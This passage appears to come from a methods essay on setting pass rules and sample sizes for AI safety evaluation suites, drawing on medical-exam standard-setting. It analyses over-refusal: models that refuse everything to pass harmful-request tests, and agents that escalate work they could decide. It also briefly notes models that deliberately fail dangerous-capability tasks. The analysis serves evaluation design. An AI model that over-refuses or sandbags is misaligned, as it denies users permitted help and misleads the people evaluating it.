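Some evidence also suggests that models refuse different kinds of harm to much the same degree. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on harmful requests from 18 categories in ten languages. They required the main factor to be at least 3 times as strong as the next to treat safety as a single trait, and it was 7.37 times as strong. On a second dataset the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline. This is compatible with the several factors that Fonseca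 Rivera and colleagues found, because Zhang and colleagues used only harmful requests and so left out over-refusal and truthfulness.

Educational testers have long had to decide when part of a test deserves its own score. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed statistical guidelines for this, and Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, reduced them to an approximate formula:

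value = 1.15 + 0.51*r*₁ − 0.67*r*₂

*r*₁ is the sub-test's reliability, or how free its score is from random error, and *r*₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for such error. If the value is above 1, the sub-test's score predicts a future result on the same material better than the total does. In one medical exam, a sub-test with *r*₁ = 0.86 and *r*₂ = 0.41 had a value of 1.3. Another, with *r*₁ = 0.59 and *r*₂ = 0.82, had a value of 0.9, so its score was not worth reporting.

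Most sub-tests fail this kind of check. *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest*, a paper from Cambridge Assessment, mentions an analysis of 94 sub-tests in which only 16 added any information to the total score. On HarmBench, a test made up of only the direct and contextual items would have *r*₂ = 0.785, so each group would need a reliability above about 0.74 to justify a separate score. This threshold is only a rough guide, because Feinberg and Wainer derived the formula from simulations of exams for people.

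The formula helps in deciding which scores to report, but not in deciding where to set a floor, because it concerns test takers in general and a release decision concerns one model. Suppose that fraud and weapons scores correlate at 0.97 across 80 models, and that the weapons sub-test has a reliability of 0.73. The formula gives the weapons score a value of 0.87, which is too low to justify reporting it. But if the 81st model refuses every fraud request and helps with weapons, the evaluator needs the weapons score.

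Zhang and colleagues' results include such exceptions. Grok's eight non-reasoning configurations responded unsafely to 35.4% of the English prompts but only 18.8% of the Bengali ones. Zhang and colleagues had expected the opposite from earlier research, but 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English. A designer who reported one score for all languages because of the single strong factor would have missed these differences.

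### What the statistics leave out

Item response theory describes differences between models, so an item that every model passes adds no information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped such items, along with unanswered ones, which reduced their pool from 5,255 to 5,067. But suppose one of the dropped items asks for instructions to make a nerve agent, and every model so far has refused. If the next model complies, that one result may matter more to the release decision than all the other results in the suite.

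Methods that shorten a suite make this worse. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) nearly reproduced the ranking of models on AIR-Bench 2024 with six items per model, chosen for each model from the benchmark's 5,694. That saves a lot of money if you only want a ranking, but six items can test at most six of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories.

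Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page marks that benchmark as saturated, which is a good reason to take it out of a mean but not to stop running it. A set of requests that nearly every model refuses is well suited to a high floor, because a model that falls below the floor has failed a test that nearly every other model passes.

The pools of models are also small by the standards of educational testing, and many of the models are related. Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations come from 16 base models run with different settings. The 81 models in the HarmBench audit include several versions from the same developers, which share training methods and data. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that estimates of an item's difficulty and discrimination apply only to the models used to produce them, so a designer would have to repeat the estimates as newer models are released.

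Correlations between scores can be misleading when only a few models are tested. Wang and colleagues compared how well models recognised harmless records in R-Judge with how safely they behaved in AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

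An analyst who runs each item only once could also mistake random variation in responses for several separate behaviours. When Zhang and colleagues simulated data in which a single trait determined safety, the main component explained only 24% of the variance with one response per prompt, but 73% with ten.

Even a reliable factor doesn't measure how much harm a failure would cause. A designer can use statistics to find where a score mixes different behaviours and should be divided further, but not to justify merging a grave hazard into a larger group. On HarmBench, the clearest statistical division is between copyright and everything else. A designer who made only that division would give copyright its own floor and leave the 56 chemical and biological items in a group of 298. A model could then fail all 56 and still score 81% on that group.

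## Choosing the rule that combines the sub-tests

After choosing the sub-tests, the designer has to choose a rule that turns their scores into a verdict. Model A met a required mean of 95% despite scoring 60% on one sub-test, while Model B scored 94% on all ten and failed. Under some other rules, Model B passes and Model A fails. We can compare the rules by assuming that every score is exact, with no luck involved, and asking what sort of model could pass each one.

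### Seven rules and two models

Write *sᵢ* for the score on sub-test *i*, *wᵢ* for its weight and *fᵢ* for its floor. Under a weighted mean, a model passes if

*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *wₙsₙ* ≥ *T*

This is a compensatory rule, because a high score on one sub-test can make up for a low score on another.

Under a conjunctive rule, every sub-test has to reach its own floor:

*sᵢ* ≥ *fᵢ* for every *i*

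If every sub-test has a 90% floor, Model A fails and Model B passes. But a model that fails ten items in every sub-test also passes, even though its 100 total failures are twice as many as the 95% mean allows.

A designer who dislikes both results can require both the mean and the floors. With a 95% mean and 90% floors, Model A fails on its tenth sub-test and Model B fails on the mean. A floor matters only if it is higher than the lowest score the mean already allows, 1 − (1 − *T*)/*w*. With ten equal sub-tests and a 99% mean, that score is 90%, so a 90% floor changes nothing.

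Another option is to require at least *m* sub-tests to reach their floors. This limits how many weak areas a model can have, but not how weak they are. If nine out of ten sub-tests must reach 90%, both models pass. Model A would pass even with a score of zero on the tenth, which is lower than the 95% mean allows. If the floor rises to 95%, Model A still passes because it reaches the floor on nine sub-tests, while Model B fails because it reaches it on none.

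Under a critical-item rule, a model fails the whole suite if it fails any item designated as critical. The sub-test scores don't show whether Model A or Model B would pass, because that depends on which items each model failed. If the only critical item is a request for a nerve agent, Model A may have refused and Model B may have complied. Unlike a mean, this rule doesn't become more lenient when the designer adds easy items. But one mistaken verdict by the judge can decide the result, and so can one badly chosen item, such as the begging email that two models answered in SimpleSafetyTests.

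With severity weights, a failure costs more if it is more harmful. If failing item *j* costs *vⱼ* points, the score is

1 − (sum of *vⱼ* over failed items)/(sum of *vⱼ* over all items)

Suppose the tenth sub-test is about explosives and each of its items counts ten times as much as an item in any other sub-test. The suite is then worth 1,900 points, and Model A loses 9 + 400 = 409, so its score drops to 78.5%. If the tenth sub-test is instead about politeness and its items count a tenth as much as the others, Model A scores 98.6%. Model B scores 94.0% in both cases because it does equally well on every sub-test.

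Severity weights address the main complaint about the plain mean, which is that an answer about explosives counted the same as a rude reply. But they are still compensatory, meaning that good results on some sub-tests can offset failures on others. The designer has to decide how many rude replies are as bad as one answer about explosives, and I know of no measurement that would settle the number.

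The weights also have less effect as the suite grows. A model with perfect scores elsewhere can fail nine of the 100 explosives items and still reach 95%. If the designer later adds 1,000 minor items, it can fail 14 of the explosives items and still reach 95%.

Finally, the designer can apply safety gates before scoring quality. A model that misses any floor gets no quality score, and the rest are ranked, for example by how well they write code. With gates at 90%, Model B is ranked, but Model A is excluded however good its code is.

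| Rule | Model A | Model B | Lowest passing score on the tenth sub-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 95% | Pass | Fail | 50% |
| Floor of 90% on every sub-test | Fail | Pass | 90% |
| 95% mean plus 90% floors | Fail | Fail | 90% |
| Nine of ten sub-tests at 90% | Pass | Pass | 0% |
| No failure on a critical item | Depends on the items | Depends on the items | *c*%, if *c* of its 100 items are critical |
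| 95% severity-weighted mean, tenth sub-test counted tenfold | Fail | Fail | 91% |
| Gates at 90%, then a quality score | Not ranked | Ranked | 90% |

A dangerous-capability suite sets a maximum success rate for each field instead of a minimum. The model passes only if its rate is at or below the maximum in every field, so low rates in nine fields can't make up for a rate above the maximum in the tenth.

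### Arguments for a total and for floors

A single total is easy to read because anyone can compare 95.1% with 94.0% without knowing what the sub-tests are, but readers can therefore miss a 60% score on privacy. The lowest sub-test score is also a single number, and "95.1% overall, lowest 60% on privacy" is almost as easy to understand.

Reporting only a total also makes it harder for a developer to pick flattering results, such as by announcing only the best three of ten sub-test scores. This only works if the designer fixed the sub-tests and weights before seeing any results, since splitting or merging sub-tests changes the total. But if the developer has to publish every sub-test score and apply a rule fixed in advance, a floor on each sub-test leaves no more room for selection than a mean does.

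Totals are most useful for tracking one model over time. Suppose the next version of Model B passes 91 items in each sub-test, down from 94. It still clears every 90% floor, so it still passes under the conjunctive rule, but its failures have risen from 60 to 90. The developer can see this decline in the mean, which drops by three points. The mean doesn't change when gains cancel out losses, so the developer also needs the list of newly failed items.

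The argument for setting a floor on each sub-test is that harms don't offset each other. Someone injured by a bomb is no better off because the model refused to write a stranger's phishing email. Averaging the scores lets a better result on one sub-test make up for a worse result on another at a fixed rate, and few people would defend that rate if it were explicit.

One objection is that some weaknesses are too minor to block a release. Designers can address this by setting different floors for different hazards, or none for minor ones. Using the same floor for every sub-test is simpler. *Analysis of OSCE-based clinical competency assessment among critical care medicine residents* describes a Chinese examination that does something similar, with a pass mark of 80 points on each of seven stations, from history taking to specialist procedures. But the same floor is more demanding on a harder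 sub-test.

A more serious objection is that each extra floor gives a model another way to fail, even if it is good overall. People who run medical exams have data on how much this matters.

### What clinical examinations show

Educators have argued about compensatory and conjunctive standards for decades. In the 1990s, for example, *Issues in the application of a conjunctive/compensatory standard-setting model*, by Ellett, Loup and Naik, examined a mixed standard for certifying teachers. The closest parallel to a safety suite is the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, in which candidates carry out a simulated clinical task at each of a series of stations. A candidate who does very well at a few stations could reach the total pass mark despite failing most of the others, so many examiners also require a minimum number of stations passed.

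Homer (2026), in *A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement*, studied this rule in the clinical examination that doctors who qualified abroad take to work in the UK. Candidates had to reach a total pass mark, which included a margin for measurement error, and also pass enough stations. The data cover 32,234 candidate results from 549 sittings between January 2024 and November 2025, most with 16 stations.

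Before 2024, the minimum was fixed at ten stations out of 16. It now varies with the difficulty of the sitting. The examiners plot each candidate's total score against the number of stations passed, draw the line of best fit, read off the number of stations at the total pass mark, and round up. In the 16-station sittings, this gave a minimum of nine stations 51.3% of the time, ten stations 48.1% of the time, and 11 in the rest.

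Homer applied the old and new minimums to the same results, so differences between groups of candidates can't explain the differences in pass rates. The counts also show how many candidates would have passed under each requirement alone.

| Requirement | Candidates passing | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total score only | 22,451 | 69.7% |
| Variable station minimum only | 22,328 | 69.3% |
| Fixed station minimum only | 19,988 | 62.0% |
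| Total score and variable minimum | 20,535 | 63.7% |
| Total score and fixed minimum | 19,020 | 59.0% |

The total score and the variable minimum are about equally strict, which is expected because the examiners derive the minimum from the total pass mark. The two measures also agree closely, with a typical correlation of 0.88 within a sitting. Still, 3,709 candidates (11.5%) met one requirement and missed the other, so their results depend on the rule. Requiring both gives a pass rate about six points lower than requiring either one alone.

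The exact minimum matters too. Switching from a fixed to a variable minimum seldom changed it by more than one station, but 1,529 candidates got a different result, and all but seven of them passed instead of failing.

Homer compared verdicts and did not follow the candidates into practice, so the results do not show which rule selects better doctors. Homer also proposed the variable method and has worked as a paid consultant to the examination's panel, so the conclusion that the method works well calls for some caution, though this has little bearing on the counts.

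An earlier study of the same examination had a similar result. Homer (2023), in *Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments*, modelled the results of 18,490 candidates, mostly over 18 stations. The pass rate was 84.5% on the total score alone and 79.2% when candidates also had to pass a variable minimum number of stations. About a quarter of those who failed under the combined rule had reached the total pass mark and failed only because of the station minimum.

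These minimums are lenient compared with a floor on every sub-test, since a candidate can fail six or seven of 16 stations and still pass. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, Toale, Morris and colleagues (2024) tested 13 trainee surgeons at eight stations. Nine passed on the total score, and nine passed when they also had to pass at least half the stations. Only one would have passed under a rule requiring a pass at all eight.

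All seven senior trainees passed under both rules that Toale and colleagues tried, so a floor on every station would have failed at least six of them. Thirteen people are far too few to estimate pass rates, but under any conjunctive rule, the pass rate can't be higher than the pass rate on the hardest part, and only four of the 13 passed the emergency laparotomy station. An evaluator with floors on 50 sub-tests should closely examine the one that most models fail, because a fault there could decide nearly every verdict.

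### Why examiners limit compensation

In Homer and Russell (2021), in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*, the usual reason for a station minimum is patient safety.

 

They cite a 1996 study in which expert judges strongly rejected fully compensatory rules for high-stakes clinical tests. They also suggest that examiners add requirements to feel safer about the result, because they often plan an examination's content before the stations exist and don't check afterwards that it covers what they meant to test. They write that it is an open question whether this reassurance is justified. Designers of safety suites could fall into the same habit, and a minimum score on a sub-test doesn't address hazards that the sub-test leaves out.

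Homer and Russell see a stronger case for limiting compensation when an examination tests clearly different abilities. If the skills are closely related, people who do well on one tend to do well on the rest, so the choice of rule matters less. This is another reason for a safety suite to set separate minimum scores for refusal and over-refusal.

They are also sceptical of the "killer station", a station that a candidate must pass to pass the examination, because one result is too unreliable to fail a candidate on its own. The same objection applies to critical items, but the evaluator can partly address it by running each item many times.

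Some clinical tests use critical steps. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* reports on training in Nigeria for health workers who fit hormonal contraceptive devices. On a checklist of 62 items, trainees had to perform all the critical steps correctly and score at least 80% on the others. A trainee who got even one critical step wrong failed the station, but could try again after further instruction.

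Other examiners combine several rules. The University of Aberdeen's *MBChB OSCE passmark* (2021) requires medical students to reach a total pass mark, with an added margin for error, and to pass at least two thirds of the stations. At Michigan State University, according to *Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students*, students had to show minimum competence in communication, history taking and physical examination separately to pass a case, and had to pass at least four of six cases. Under this rule, good communication can't make up for a poor physical examination within a case, but a student can still fail two cases and pass overall.

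### Release rules for AI agents

Two recent proposals apply non-compensatory rules to AI. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) describes a method for companies that use AI agents in their own work. The company writes numbered rules for the agent's behaviour and turns each into test cases. Rules on safety, and on when the agent must hold back, require a 100% pass rate, while rules on quality have a lower threshold, such as 95%. The agent passes a case only if it succeeds in every one of three to five runs, a measure called pass^k.

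How a missing verdict is scored also depends on the type of rule. If the judge can't reach a conclusion, Song counts the case as a failure for a safety rule, but for a quality rule leaves it out of the score and reports it separately.

Song sorts every run into one of five outcome classes, starting with the most severe:

1. Prohibited action, such as leaking personal data.
2. Incorrect conclusion, such as misapplying a policy.
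3. Avoidable abstention, where the agent refuses or passes the case to a human although it had the evidence and authority to act.
4. Appropriate abstention, where it holds back for good reason.
5. Correct resolution.

The classes are ranked but have no point values, so nobody has to decide how many wrong conclusions equal one data leak. The number of prohibited actions must be zero, and avoidable abstentions have a separate limit.

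This invented example applies the rule to an agent that approves product reviews. The agent sends too many angry reviews to human moderators, so someone edits its instructions. An automated search produces a third version of the instructions, rejecting any change that worsens the results for a group of cases. The table shows how many cases each version passed in each group.

| Version | Ordinary reviews (120) | Unclear or outdated policy (40) | Cases it need not escalate (20) | Personal data (20) | Total (200) |
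|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 114 | 38 | 10 | 20 | 182 (91.0%) |
| Edited by hand | 119 | 38 | 17 | 17 | 191 (95.5%) |
| Refined by search | 118 | 39 | 18 | 20 | 195 (97.5%) |

The hand-edited version beats the current one by 4.5 points, but it approves three reviews that contain personal data, so the 100% rule blocks it. (Song prints totals of 93.5% and 95.5% for the two new versions, which don't match the counts.)

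The refined version moves on to the next stage of testing, though Song's own rules may not allow it. It scored 39 out of 40 in the second group, which combines a quality rule with a 95% threshold and an abstention rule that requires 100%. If the one failed case belongs to the abstention rule, the version should have been blocked. The example is meant to show the dangers of totals, but its own group score hides whether the version met the 100% requirement.

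The search accepts a new version only if it does at least as well as the old one in every group, does better in at least one, and takes no prohibited action. This prevents gains in one group from offsetting losses in another, but it also rejects an update that fixes 50 failures and causes one new failure elsewhere. Song has not measured how the method performs with a real model and names a controlled study as the most important next step.

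ADMITBench, the framework by Misra and colleagues for advice to operators of industrial plants, uses gates. Each recommendation has to pass five in turn. It must be complete and well formed, rest on valid evidence, show enough understanding of the hazard, stay within the system's authority and the plant's procedures, and have acceptable physical consequences. If it fails any of them, it gets no overall score. If it passes them all, its score is

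*A* = 0.15*s*₁ + 0.15*s*₂ + 0.20*s*₃ + 0.30*s*₄ + 0.20*s*₅

where *s*₁ to *s*₄ measure the quality of the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, the admissibility of the action and its physical consequences, and *s*₅ measures how useful the action is compared with other admissible ones. Misra and colleagues describe the weights as reporting choices for this release and recommend checking whether other plausible weights change the comparison.

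A failed recommendation gets a blank instead of a zero, to keep it out of the ranking. An average of the scores therefore leaves out the failures and can hide them. Suppose one system passes the gates on 50 of 100 cases and averages 0.9 on those, while another passes on 95 and averages 0.8. The first has the higher average although half its advice was inadmissible. Misra and colleagues also ask for the number of failures at each gate, which a reader should look at before the average.

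The gates also apply to one recommendation at a time, so an evaluator who wants a verdict on the whole system still needs a rule for how many recommendations may fail, and in which kinds of case. Misra and colleagues don't propose such a rule, and they report no results for any model.

### A model that refuses everything

If all ten sub-tests contain only harmful requests, a model that refuses every request scores 100% on each of them. This useless model passes every safety rule described so far, including the critical items.

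Adding a sub-test of harmless requests to the mean doesn't reliably fix this. With ten sub-tests of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, the model that refuses everything scores 90.9% and fails at a 95% threshold. With 20 sub-tests of harmful requests, it scores 95.2% and passes. The harmless requests need a floor of their own, which makes the criterion two-sided:

*s*(harmful) ≥ *f*(harmful) and *s*(harmless) ≥ *f*(harmless)

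The first score is the share of harmful requests the model handles safely, and the second is the share of harmless ones it answers helpfully. Suppose a model refuses a fixed share *q* of all requests regardless of content. It then scores *q* on the harmful requests and at most 1 − *q* on the harmless ones, so the two scores add up to no more than 100%. If the two minimum scores add up to more than 100%, say 95% and 90%, a model can't reach both by refusing at random and has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

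The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones. If they are all about recipes and holidays, a model can pass by refusing anything that contains the word "bomb", including a question about bath bombs. The judge should also check that each answer does what the user asked, because a model can avoid refusing by giving a friendly reply that doesn't help.

A single floor across all harmless requests can hide a failure, as any total can. With ten equally large topics and a 90% floor, a model could refuse every harmless question about self-harm, including those from worried parents, and still pass. The Michigan State rule suggests a remedy, which is to set two floors for each hazard, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones, and require the model to reach both.

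Song's limit on avoidable abstention serves the same purpose for agents. In the product-review example, the current version handles all the personal-data cases correctly but escalates 10 of the 20 cases it could have decided itself. Song ties the limit to how many cases the human reviewers can handle, but the example contract gives no figure for the limit.

ADMITBench counts holding, verifying and escalating as valid actions when the system lacks enough evidence or authority. In one test case, escalation is the only acceptable response. But a chemical plant's rules can specify when a delay becomes unsafe, so a system that always waits can fail the gate on physical consequences.

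Refusal causes a similar problem in a dangerous-capability suite, where a model that declines every task stays below every ceiling. A floor on harmless tasks that need the same tools and skills would reveal a model that refuses everything or a broken test set-up, but not a model that deliberately fails only the dangerous tasks.

### Which rule suits which purpose

Most suites need more than one of these rules. A release decision might depend on a few critical items, a floor for each serious hazard and a floor for harmless requests, while the developer uses a mean to track progress.

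| Purpose | Suitable rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking one model across versions | Mean over a fixed set of sub-tests, with the lowest score and the newly failed items | Gains can hide losses |
| Deciding on a release when several hazards are serious | A floor for each hazard | A model can be mediocre everywhere and pass |
| The same decision, with a limit on failures overall | Mean plus floors | Floors have no effect if the mean already guarantees them |
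| Blocking a few outcomes that nobody would accept | Critical items, each checked by a person and run repeatedly | One wrong verdict can decide the result |
| Comparing failures that differ in harm but can reasonably offset each other | Severity-weighted mean | Someone has to choose the weights, and minor items dilute them |
| Checking broad competence where a few weak areas are acceptable | Minimum number of sub-tests passed | A model can score zero on the rest |
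| Choosing the most useful of several safe models or actions | Safety gates, then a quality score | An average over what passed hides how much failed |
| Preventing a pass through blanket refusal | Separate floors for harmful and harmless requests | Depends on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Limiting dangerous capabilities | A ceiling for each field, with a floor on comparable harmless tasks | Misses deliberate failure on the dangerous tasks |

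## Setting thresholds and sample sizes

Each score is an estimate from a sample of items, although the comparison of rules treated it as exact. The 100 fraud items stand for all the fraudulent requests that users might make, and a different 100 would have given a somewhat different score. A model can therefore miss or clear a floor by chance, and how often that happens depends on where the floor is set and how many items there are.

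### Where a threshold can come from

The most defensible starting point for a threshold is the amount of harm the people responsible will tolerate. Suppose a service expects 10,000 requests for scam messages a year, and its operator will accept at most 100 usable answers. The model may then fail on at most 1% of these requests, so the minimum score on the fraud sub-test should be 99%.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established risk-management standards work from tolerable risk in this way, while developers of frontier AI mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A capability threshold doesn't specify how likely or severe a harm may be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 20% on defining its risk tolerance because it described unacceptable scenarios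 without setting a maximum probability for them.

The operator also needs to know how common each kind of request is and how much harm an answer does, and benchmarks seldom help with either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail rates, typically giving a single figure without a confidence interval. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those justify their scale on principled grounds. The review recommends combining failure rates with estimates of how often such requests occur in real use, and shows that two systems with similar scores can then differ tenfold in risk. It also suggests a safety margin like those in engineering, since a test never covers everything. With a tenfold margin, the operator above would need a fraud floor of 99.9%.

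A designer without such figures can compare the model with a fixed reference model, as the AILuminate benchmark does, or with the model's predecessor. There is some evidence that a predecessor's record is a good guide. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, predicted how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways by having it answer messages from real ChatGPT conversations. Their predictions were more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same in only 11 of the 20 categories, and were no better on average.

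But a model that is no worse than its predecessor is safe enough only if the predecessor was. And if the rule lets each release score one point lower than the last, to allow for sampling error, scores can fall five points over five releases without any release breaking the rule.

The threshold is often someone's judgement. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested whether models know the rules that Australian doctors must follow. Epstein required a score of 95%, reasoning that one error in ten is too many when a rule decides a subsidy or a vaccine, but describes the figure as a personal judgement, not a standard. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reports a rule of thumb for safety-critical uses, which is that many teams accept catastrophic errors in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test scenarios.

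Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), who work for Singapore's government technology agency, tested two of its chatbots before release. In *Measuring What Matters*, they say it is difficult to set a general figure for "safe enough" because acceptable risk differs between organisations, sectors and uses. Until the industry has clearer standards, they advise each organisation to use its first results as a baseline, define acceptable risk for its own situation, and have people read the failed responses to decide whether they are tolerable.

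This advice is sensible for improving a chatbot, but a baseline isn't a pass criterion. An application whose score rises from 60% to 80% may still be unfit for release. Goh and colleagues also point out that a poor score need not rule out deployment, since measures outside the model, such as requiring users to log in, can make attacks less likely. A designer who relies on such measures should include them in the calculation of tolerable harm before setting the threshold, rather than raise them for the first time after a failure.

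### What a clean result shows

Suppose a model passes all 100 items in a sub-test. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the items are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model has no failures in 100 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 2.95%. A model with a higher failure rate would pass all 100 less than one time in twenty. For *n* trials without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

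To find how many clean items would show a failure rate below 1%, put *p* = 0.01 and solve for *n*:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1

The evaluator needs 299 items with no failures. Each failure allowed increases the number of items needed, as the table shows. The evaluator has to choose the row before testing, because adding items until the result fits would give the model extra chances to pass.

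| Failures | 95% upper limit with 100 items | Items needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95% | 299 |
| 1 | 4.66% | 473 |
| 2 | 6.16% | 628 |
| 3 | 7.57% | 773 |

To show with 95% confidence for each of ten hazards that the failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 items with no failures in every sub-test, or 2,990 in total. If 300 items were split evenly across the ten sub-tests and none failed, the result would show only that the overall failure rate for that mix of hazards is below 1%. Each sub-test would have 30 items, enough to show only that the failure rate for its hazard is below 9.5%.

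AIR-Bench 2024 measures a model's overall refusal rate much more precisely than its rate in a single risk category. The review of 210 benchmarks criticises it for presenting an 89% refusal rate without a confidence interval. With 5,694 prompts, the interval would be about 0.8 points either way if the prompts were independent. But the 314 risk categories average about 18 prompts each, and a model that refused all 18 in a category could still fail 15% of the time there.

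In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) made the same calculation for eight widely used suites. Seven have at least 299 prompts, so a clean result on any one of them would rule out a 1% failure rate. The largest has 2,100, so none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. These counts are for whole suites, and the sub-tests are smaller still. A developer with access to real traffic may be able to rule out even lower rates. Williams and colleagues aimed to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in about 0.003% of responses. Ruling out a rate that low takes around 100,000 clean responses, and they had about 1.3 million conversations.

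A test with no failures can also support a useful claim when the sample is small, if the tolerance is loose enough. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a fault-detection method raised no false signals on 20 fault-free components. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-signal rate, below the 20% tolerance set beforehand. Reporting only "no false signals" would have sounded better, but it would have left out how high the rate could plausibly be.

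Requiring zero failures on every sub-test can reject good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the maximum allowed, has a 74% chance of passing one 299-item sub-test but only a 5% chance of passing all ten. Allowing up to three failures in 773 items per sub-test keeps the same standard of proof and raises the model's chance of passing all ten to 92%, but it increases the suite from 2,990 items to 7,730.

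The 95% level is a convention too, and Kaur instead sets the threshold by comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the evaluator initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To justify release, a result with no failures should be at least 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, this takes 915 items without a failure. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes 9,204.

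Comparing two models takes more items than setting a limit for one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 items per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. So an evaluator who sets the threshold at the previous model's failure rate, perhaps to avoid estimating how much harm is tolerable, may need a much larger suite.

### What floors cost a good model

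A third hypothetical model, Model C, would pass 97% of all possible items on each of ten hazards. The suite has 100 items per hazard, as before, so Model C fails about 30 of the 1,000 items, give or take about five. A 95% overall threshold allows 50 failures, so Model C meets it more than 99.9% of the time.

Now put a 95% floor on every sub-test. Model C expects three failures per sub-test and may have five. The chance of five or fewer in 100 is 0.919, which sounds safe enough, but it has to happen ten times:

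0.919¹⁰ = 0.43

So Model C fails the suite 57% of the time, even though its true pass rate is above the floor on every sub-test. Anyone who then looked at the sub-test it failed would probably find six or seven failures and might start fixing a weakness that doesn't exist.

Lowering the floor to 90% solves this. Model C may now fail up to ten items per sub-test, and it meets all ten floors 99.8% of the time. However, the lower floor also makes it easier for a weaker model to pass. Model D matches Model C on nine hazards but would pass only 85% of items on the tenth. It almost never passes with a 95% floor, but with a 90% floor its weak sub-test passes by chance about one time in ten.

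| Rule | Items per sub-test | Model C passes the suite | Model D passes the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 95% | 100 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| Floors at 95% | 100 | 43% | under 0.1% |
| Floors at 90% | 100 | 99.8% | 10% |
| Floors at 95% | 400 | 90% | under 0.1% |
| Floors at 90% | 400 | over 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Floors at 90%, with 95% confidence | 100 | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Floors at 90%, with 95% confidence | 400 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

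With 100 items per sub-test, the designer has to choose between rejecting good models and passing bad ones. With 400, a floor of 90% separates the two almost perfectly. The designer should set the floor between the score they want to accept and the score they want to reject, and use enough items that chance seldom puts a model on the wrong side of the floor. If those two scores were 97% and 95%, even 400 items would be far too few.

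The last two rows use a stricter floor than the 90% score required in the others. The model has to score high enough to show, with 95% confidence, that its true pass rate is above 90%. With 100 items, that allows at most four failures. Model B, which passed 94 items in every sub-test, meets the ordinary floor on all ten but the stricter one on none, because six failures in 100 are compatible with a true failure rate of 11.5%. The stricter floor is right for a grave hazard, since the developer is claiming that the model is safe and should have to show it. But it needs the larger sample, or nearly every model will fail it.

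An evaluator can also allow a third verdict, "undecided", for when the test is too small to show whether a model passes. Epstein passes a model if its whole confidence interval is above the threshold, fails it if the whole interval is below, and leaves the result undecided if the interval includes the threshold. GPT-6 Astra Pro, the highest-scoring model, answered 92.7% of 137 questions correctly. Its interval ran from 87.1% to 96.0%, which included the 95% threshold, so its result was undecided. At the same accuracy, about 345 questions would have put the whole interval below the threshold.

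A release decision should treat an undecided result as "not yet passed." The evaluator can then run more items, but each new batch gives the model another chance to pass by luck. The plan should therefore limit the number of batches and adjust the confidence level to account for them.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, looks at the same problem for whole tests instead of items. If a good model has a 5% chance of failing each test and the tests are independent, 59.9% of good models will pass every test when there are ten, and 35.8% when there are 20. Allowing a few failures would let more good models pass. But Pollanen's calculations assume that every test is an imperfect measure of the same thing, so they don't justify waiving a requirement that is mandatory in its own right. For example, passing a sub-test on fraud is poor evidence that a model failed one on explosives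 through bad luck.

Tests of the same thing also tend to be wrong about the same models. Suppose a bad model has a 30% chance of passing each of 20 tests. If the tests are independent, it almost never passes them all. With a moderate correlation between the tests (0.3 in Pollanen's mathematical model), it passes them all about once in 1,100 attempts. At that rate, if a developer is choosing among 1,000 bad versions and ten good ones, about one in seven of the versions that pass will be bad. These figures come from a mathematical model, not real release decisions, but they are a reason to doubt that a new sub-test resembling an old one adds much protection.

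### Multiple testing in both directions

Statisticians usually warn that running many tests produces false findings, and the standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. Whether a safety suite needs this remedy depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

To claim that a model is safe on every part, the evaluator must test each part at the 5% level, but doesn't need a stricter level to correct for the number of tests. Suppose the model is unsafe on fraud. The evaluator can wrongly declare it safe on every part only if it passes the fraud sub-test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. The model must also pass the other nine sub-tests, which can't make the mistake more likely.

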